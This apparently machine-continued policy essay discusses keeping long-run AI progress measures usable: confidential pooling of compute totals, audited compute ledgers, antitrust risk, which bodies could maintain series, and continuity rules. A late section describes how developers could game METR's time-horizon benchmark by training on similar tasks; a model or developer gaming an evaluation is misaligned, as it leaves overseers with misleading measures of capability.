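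An index also helps when a new company joins. Suppose five companies report a total of 100 in the first year and 150 in the second, when a sixth joins and reports 15. Publishing the second-year total with and without the newcomer would link the two groups, but it would also reveal the newcomer's 15. The collector can instead publish index values of 100 for the first year and 150 for the second. If the six companies' total then doubles from 165 to 330 in the third year, the index doubles to 300. The index has no break, and the newcomer's figure is never published. However, if the total for any year is leaked or disclosed, readers can convert the whole index back into levels.

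The collector can add noise to the totals without changing their growth rate by multiplying every year's total by the same secret factor. A factor of 1.08, for example, makes every published total 8 percent too high. If the factor changes each year, growth can seem to speed up or slow down by chance.

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bans adding noise to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies should preferably use rounding, grouping and ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. External researchers who work with the bureau's confidential data can still use other methods if they state that their views are their own.

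Data users object that the order leaves agencies only two crude methods. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that modern methods often give more accurate results than rounding, and warns that details about neighbourhoods and rural areas may disappear. The order barely affects most of the Census Bureau's economic indicators, because they already rely on withholding figures. But the bureau is looking for a replacement for the noise in County Business Patterns, its local business statistics, and that change could cause a break in the series. The collector of an AI series should record how it protects confidential figures along with its other methods and, if the protection method changes, publish totals under both the old and new methods for an overlapping period.

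Under CIPSEA, an agency can also disclose a company's data if the company gives informed consent. In the unsafe group, both A and B would have to agree, because A could also work out that B's figure of 35 is at most 40, which is 14 percent too high. Consent would probably be easier to get for figures too old to help a rival.

### Company compute ledgers

An industry total shows how much computing power developers have or use, but a maintainer may also want to know what they use it for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a ledger of its computing power, publish a summary, and have an auditor check it. They want companies to shift computing power away from making models more capable, and the ledger would show whether a company had done so.

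The proposal has four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. For most jobs it also records which model and data the job used.

2. It converts the chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. AI systems and staff decide together which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps to make models more capable. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

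3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and likely errors. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work, so that readers can judge the sorting.

4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the example output, 64 percent of computing power goes to capabilities research and 2 percent to serving customers whose data feed back into training, so capabilities work would take 66 percent. Another 19 percent serves other customers, 4 percent runs filters against misuse, 4 percent goes to other research, and 7 percent is idle. After a shift of the kind Dean and Larsen want, the capabilities share would be 20 percent.

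Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to mislead. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then. Companies have yet to build such a system, and in the blog version of the proposal Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any given detail. If the 6 percent means six percentage points of all computing power, a published figure of 66 percent could reflect a true value anywhere from 60 to 72 percent. A fall to 20 percent would still be clear, but a drift of two points a year would take several years to detect.

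Sorting the jobs is the weak point for a long series. Dean and Larsen accept that capabilities work has no precise definition, so an auditor could approve two companies that draw the line differently. The AI systems that sort the jobs will also change, so each company would need to run the old and new systems on the same period's jobs, as with the models that rate Anthropic's research.

Frequent publication would also reveal short-term changes. If a company's capabilities share jumped from 60 to 75 percent in one fortnight, rivals could guess that a large training run had begun. Quarterly averages from the same ledger would hide the start date and work just as well for a long-run measure.

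Like the allocation Anthropic has already published, the example gives shares without a total, which a confidential collector could supply. Suppose A has 50 units of computing power and uses 66 percent for capabilities work, B has 30 and uses 50 percent, and three smaller companies together have 20 and use 60 percent. The collector could add the resulting 33, 15 and 12 units and publish the total, 60. That total would pass the 15 percent rule, since the smaller companies' 12 is 36 percent of A's 33. It would also measure the computing power used for capabilities work, which neither the shares nor the total capacity shows.

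The public might get none of this, because the ledger's supporters care most about verification. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) describes public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than verification by auditors. If verification alone were required, a company could comply with a report that only its auditor reads.

The ledger and the statistical survey also rely on opposite incentives. Under CIPSEA, a company can report accurately because nobody may use the figure against it. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal consequences, first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or regulation. They expect this to make executives check their own figures more carefully. The same return can't be both shielded from legal use and grounds for a penalty, so companies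 would have to report the same data through two separate channels.

### Companies' objections

Companies can object that a pooled record is a target for theft. The collector can reduce the risk by storing less, as WSTS does, and the companies can even calculate a total without showing anyone their returns. In the simplest method, A adds a secret random number, such as 730, to its 50 and passes 780 to B. B adds 30 and passes on 810, and so on until E sends 830 back to A, which subtracts 730 and announces 100. But then nobody can check the returns or apply the p-percent rule, and C could work out B's return if A told C the number it had passed to B. A trusted collector is probably the better choice for a group of five.

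The burden of reporting is a weaker objection, because developers that have signed the EU's code of practice already have to record each model's training compute. They could reuse those records in a yearly return if it defined training compute the same way.

A market leader has a better reason to refuse, because rivals want its figure most and a total protects it least. SDCTools notes that a company that finds its figure exposed may stop responding or report inaccurately. The leader in the unsafe group would be right to refuse until the collector delayed the total or widened the group. But a safe total of five companies' capacity reveals so little that commercial secrecy alone is a poor reason to withhold it.

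### Antitrust limits on pooled data

Companies can also object that pooling data is legally risky, because competitors might use the shared data to fix prices or limit output. A company that answers a government survey makes no agreement with its rivals, so the problem mainly affects schemes that companies run themselves.

American companies once had numerical conditions for exchanging price and cost data. In their 1996 *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described exchanges that they would normally not challenge. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25 percent of it, and recipients had to be unable to identify any contributor's figures. The agencies wrote the conditions for health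 care, but companies in other industries also relied on them.

The five leading AI developers would have failed these conditions, even though their total passes the p-percent rule. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI has 28 percent of the five companies' combined capacity and Google DeepMind has 26 percent, both above the 25 percent cap. The cap is much stricter than a 15 percent p-rule because it requires companies outside the top two to hold at least half of any total.

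The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 because it considered them too permissive about sharing information, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In September, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and sold reports back to them, alleging that processors could work out one another's figures. The withdrawal didn't make exchanges illegal, but companies no longer had fixed numbers to follow when designing one. Courts look at how concentrated the market is and how current and detailed the data are. Publishing a total for an entire industry, based on old data, carries relatively low legal risk, though the small number of frontier developers increases it.

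In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

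The lawsuit is about an alleged agreement to slow down, not about sharing statistics. Ledgers that let rivals confirm each other's restraint are closer to that alleged agreement than a total that an outside body publishes a year late. Companies that want ledgers for pacing therefore have a stronger reason to wait for legal guidance or a legal requirement. A yearly total for measurement carries less risk and could start sooner, especially if the companies have no say in one another's figures and the public sees the total at the same time they do.

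## Choosing who maintains a measure and under what rules

A long-run measure, such as a yearly total, shows a trend only if someone collects it for a decade or more. Few of the bodies that could do this for AI exist mainly to keep statistics. The table compares nine candidates.

| Body | Mandate | Funding | Independence from developers | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public data on AI's trajectory | Mostly one foundation | Paid work for several developers | Public models and public evidence | Full, except some reports for clients |
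| METR | Judging whether developers could lose control of AI agents | Many donors | No company money, but free model use | Some internal models, by invitation | Companies may redact non-public facts |
| Stanford's AI Index | A yearly overview of AI | University and sponsors | Past sponsors include Google and OpenAI | None of its own | Full |
| US CAISI | Testing models, chiefly for security | Government budget | High, but under a political department | Voluntary agreements | The Commerce Department decides |
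| UK AI Security Institute | Research on risks from advanced AI | Government budget | High, but under a political department | Voluntary agreements | Wide, apart from companies' secrets |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | EU budget | High, as their regulator | Can demand documents and models | Narrow, because the law protects what it collects |
| OECD | Comparable statistics and policy advice | Member governments | High | What companies volunteer | Wide |
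| UN scientific panel on AI | A yearly summary of research | UN members | High | None | Wide |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety practice among its members | Members' fees | None, since developers run it | Potentially the best | Members decide |

### The candidates

Epoch AI's mandate fits best, because its core work is curating data, but most of its disclosed funding comes from one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million with a published amount, or about 96 percent. That includes a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

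Epoch AI (2026) reports spending $5 million in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before. At the 2025 rate, the October grant would last four and a half years. If spending kept growing by 70 percent a year and the grant had to cover all of it from January 2027, the money would run out around spring 2028.

Epoch AI earns money from the companies it measures. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which ranks OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind commissioned *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the index's method, and xAI has paid for model evaluations. Epoch AI seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, names its clients, and keeps 20 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier in a private holdout set. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. None of this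 shows bias, but the ECI would be easier to defend if no developer had paid for any part of it.

Epoch AI sells some of its data work as a service. In the examples in its *What is Epoch*, the client received a short private report and Epoch AI released the underlying data to everyone. This arrangement can support a long-run series because the series depends on the data, not the private advice.

METR has a stricter policy on money. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free model access. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in her running thread, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that several developers give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating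 one of their models.

METR's weakness as the maintainer of a long series is that companies decide whether to give it access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which no other nonprofit appears to have had. That access came with conditions. METR's staff acknowledge in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that they depend on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot. One result was a "silent exit option", which allowed a company to drop out without a public announcement.

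Letting a developer withdraw without telling the public may be an acceptable concession to get a first risk report. In a yearly series, it would repeat the problem of the TOP500 supercomputer list, where readers mistook missing machines for a real decline.

METR's mandate is also less suited than Epoch AI's to maintaining a long-run measure. METR measures capabilities to judge risk, so its mandate would justify dropping a measure once other evidence served that purpose better.

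Government institutes have steadier budgets than nonprofits but less control over their purpose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both began as "AI safety institutes", and their governments renamed them in 2025 as priorities moved towards security and competition. The UK institute has published useful comparisons over time, such as results from simulated cyberattacks run at a fixed token limit, but it publishes them as research rather than official statistics, so the statistics regulator that reviewed the Labour Force Survey has no role. The EU AI Office is the only one of the nine bodies that can compel answers, but it must keep most of them confidential.

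The OECD knows how to keep definitions stable across countries, and it already runs a voluntary reporting scheme in which AI developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, though the answers are text rather than figures. The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, summarises other people's research, so it would have nothing to compile if the underlying series stopped.

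Developers run the Frontier Model Forum, so readers would reasonably doubt any progress measure it published. But it is well placed to get its members to count compute the same way.

No candidate meets all five criteria, so it makes sense to divide the work. A nonprofit can compile and publish the measure, as Epoch AI and METR do now. The OECD could keep the written definition and a copy of the data, since it has no stake in the results and is unlikely to run out of money. A regulator would have to obtain the figures that companies refuse to disclose. Dividing the work is slower than leaving it all to one energetic institute, and it may not be worth the trouble for a new measure.

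### One database behind several series

Far fewer groups currently maintain these measures than publish them. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index charts notable models by country, sector, organisation, type of access and availability of training code, as well as their parameters, dataset size, training time and training compute. All nine kinds of series come from Epoch AI's database, as does the compute chart at Our World in Data. If Epoch AI stopped updating the database, all of these series would end at once. A reader who checked the AI Index's compute figures against Our World in Data would also only be comparing Epoch AI's data with itself.

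A change in a maintainer's priorities could damage a measure even if the maintainer stays in operation. For 2026, Epoch AI planned to concentrate on the frontier and track other AI development less closely. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but of the 95 notable models that the AI Index counted for 2025, only 42 came from the three most prolific developers, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. If compilers missed a quarter of the other 53, the count would fall by 14 percent, to about 82, even though developers had released just as many models. Compilers would also collect fewer parameter counts, which now come mostly from smaller and open models.

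METR and Epoch AI are mostly independent producers, but they share some inputs and people. METR's time horizons feed into Epoch AI's ECI, METR has paid Epoch AI to build a software benchmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026. Lewis suggests in *General capability and capabilities generally* that the 2024 speed-up in both measures may come from a shared measurement fault. A second producer is a real check on the first only if it uses different tasks or evidence.

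### Seven rules for continuity

Official statisticians have written rules for keeping a series usable. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics date from 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The UK has a Code of Practice for Statistics, and the US Office of Management and Budget issues directives to federal agencies. The table applies official statisticians' practice to AI measures.

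| Rule | Where it comes from | What it would mean for an AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | The UN principles call for openness about sources and methods | A public document with the unit, the coverage and the treatment of missing values |
| Advance notice | UK and US rules on announcing changes of method | At least three months' warning before a change or an ending |
| Overlap | The UK code asks for a consistent series, extended backwards where possible | Several models measured both ways before the old method stops |
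| Frozen vintages | ALFRED, an archive of past versions of US economic data | A dated copy every quarter, held by another body as well |
| Published revisions | UK and US rules on revising figures | The old value, the new value and the reason, side by side |
| Second producer | Argentina, where outside price indices exposed the official one | Another body able to produce the measure from its own evidence |
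| Named successor | NOAA's disaster database, which a nonprofit revived | A body that has agreed in advance to take over, and holds the files |

The last two rules come from failures rather than any code. Official offices are usually the only producers of their figures, and their codes are written as if the office will still exist next year, which an AI nonprofit can't assume.

Three months is a judgement based on how long testing could take. Time-horizon tests take one to two weeks per model, so testing half a dozen models could take a small team most of a quarter. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would be slightly too short for that unless the maintainer had started early.

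A maintainer's rules bind developers only if the developers agree to them. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. AEF-1 already provides some of the wording for such an agreement, and a continuity clause would be a natural addition.

### A developer ends its loss curve

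OpenAI's loss curve is a good test of the rules because no outsider can reproduce it. If talks on common limits failed, the company would have less reason to keep publishing it.

Suppose that in 2027 a developer that had promised a value every quarter stops publishing such a curve and shuts down the models behind it. The table shows this case with and without notice.

| Month | The developer gives notice | The developer goes silent |
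|---|---|---|
| January | It announces that March's value will be the last and that the old models will go in June. The maintainer publishes the notice and freezes a copy of the series. | Nothing unusual happens. |
| February | The developer runs five of its models, as they stood before reinforcement learning, on a second text that an outside body holds. | Nothing unusual happens. |
| March | It publishes the last value and the five pairs of results. | No value appears on the due date. The maintainer marks it as missing that day. |
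| April | The maintainer closes the old series and publishes the link to the new one. | The maintainer asks for an explanation and freezes a copy of the series. |
| May | Outside evaluators measure a new model on the second text. | The maintainer runs the developer's public models on reserve tasks for other measures. |
| June | The old models go. The second text is now the only test. | The old models go, and with them any chance of an overlap. |
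| December | The maintainer reviews the link and publishes any revisions. | The series is still closed. |

The five pairs matter because losses on two texts can differ in scale as well as in level. Suppose one of the developer's models had a loss of 0.90 on the old text and 1.20 on the second, and a later model had 0.74 and 1.00, with the same tokeniser throughout. The loss fell by 0.16 on the old text and by 0.20 on the second, so the maintainer multiplies each further fall on the second text by 0.8. If May's new model has a loss of 0.95 on the second text, its linked value is 0.74 − 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.70.

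If the maintainer had only the later model, they would have to assume that a fall on one text meant an equal fall on the other, which gives 0.69. That error is small in May, but after a fall of 0.20 the two methods give 0.58 and 0.54, and the gap keeps widening. The maintainer can use the other three pairs to check whether a straight line fits.

If the developer stops publishing without an announcement, the written definition and the frozen copy preserve the existing record, and the first missed publication date reveals the gap, but no rule can extend the series. Anthropic's curve, measured on different text, could show whether loss was still falling quickly elsewhere but couldn't supply the missing values. Anyone else continuing the series would need to run the developer's own models, which requires permission or a law.

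When a series begins, while the developer still wants to publish, the maintainer should settle how much notice the developer will give before changing what it discloses and how long the old and new measures will overlap. Late 2026 looks like such a time, since Kaplan wrote in December of being eager to collaborate on shared measures.

### Objections to the rules

A measure with a fixed definition can stop being useful. METR's randomised trial of how AI affects software developers' speed found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's newer data point to a material speed-up, but in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR considers the trial's method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster, so the trial probably understated the gain. Many developers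 also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task less informative than it was.

A maintainer who kept the original definition would have continued to publish a precise but misleading number. A period of overlap between the old and new methods should help, but it came too late here because the old method had stopped working before METR had a replacement. Scheduled reviews would give earlier warning. A US directive requires agencies to evaluate each principal economic indicator every three years. For AI, once a year is more realistic, though some measures will still fail between reviews.

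People also learn to game a measure that everyone watches. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post written when METR was using its first task set, points out that only 14 of the tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could hire a data vendor to write similar tasks for training.

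Small gains on such tasks have a large effect on a model's horizon. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70 percent and o3 66 percent, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about double GPT-5's and triple o3's. If all 170 tasks in that version counted equally, the five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would be eight or nine tasks.

The post's author also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the steady exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied with a different curve that also gave an exponential trend, and the author accepted that the choice probably didn't matter. The author still worried that METR's topics match what developers are trying to improve anyway. I think this is the more serious problem, because it can arise without cheating.

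Developers can game a measure more easily if its written definition describes every task. A maintainer can publish the rules for choosing and scoring tasks, keep the tasks private, and release them once they are no longer used in the test. A second producer that runs a test with its own tasks helps catch a model that improves sharply on one test but not on the other. Neither private tasks nor a second test helps when every developer trains for the same kind of work and every test uses tasks of that kind.

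Limits on development would create another kind of gaming. Lorica relays the point that if developers agreed to stop at a certain loss, they could spend the wait finding better ways to train. The published measure would not change for months, even as the methods for training the next model improved.

The UN principles offer a modest remedy for misreadings by letting statistical agencies comment publicly when people misuse their figures. The post's author suspects that the METR chart has influenced large investment decisions. One of the researchers behind the chart replied that they had been meaning to write about how people overrate and misinterpret time horizons, and then did.

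Governments can end a series or distort it, as the American and Argentine cases show. Frozen copies held outside the government preserve past values, and a second producer makes distortion visible. A successor can take over published data and methods, but not the legal power to require companies to report new data. If a country repealed its reporting law, a nonprofit that inherited the series would have to ask companies to provide the same figures voluntarily.

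Nonprofits can prepare for losing a donor more easily than for losing access to a developer's models, which nobody else can supply. A named successor with the files, and enough money set aside to pay one or two people for a year, would let a modest database survive the loss of its main funder. If a developer withdraws, readers will know which later values lack its models if the agreement requires the maintainer to name any company that leaves and give the date.
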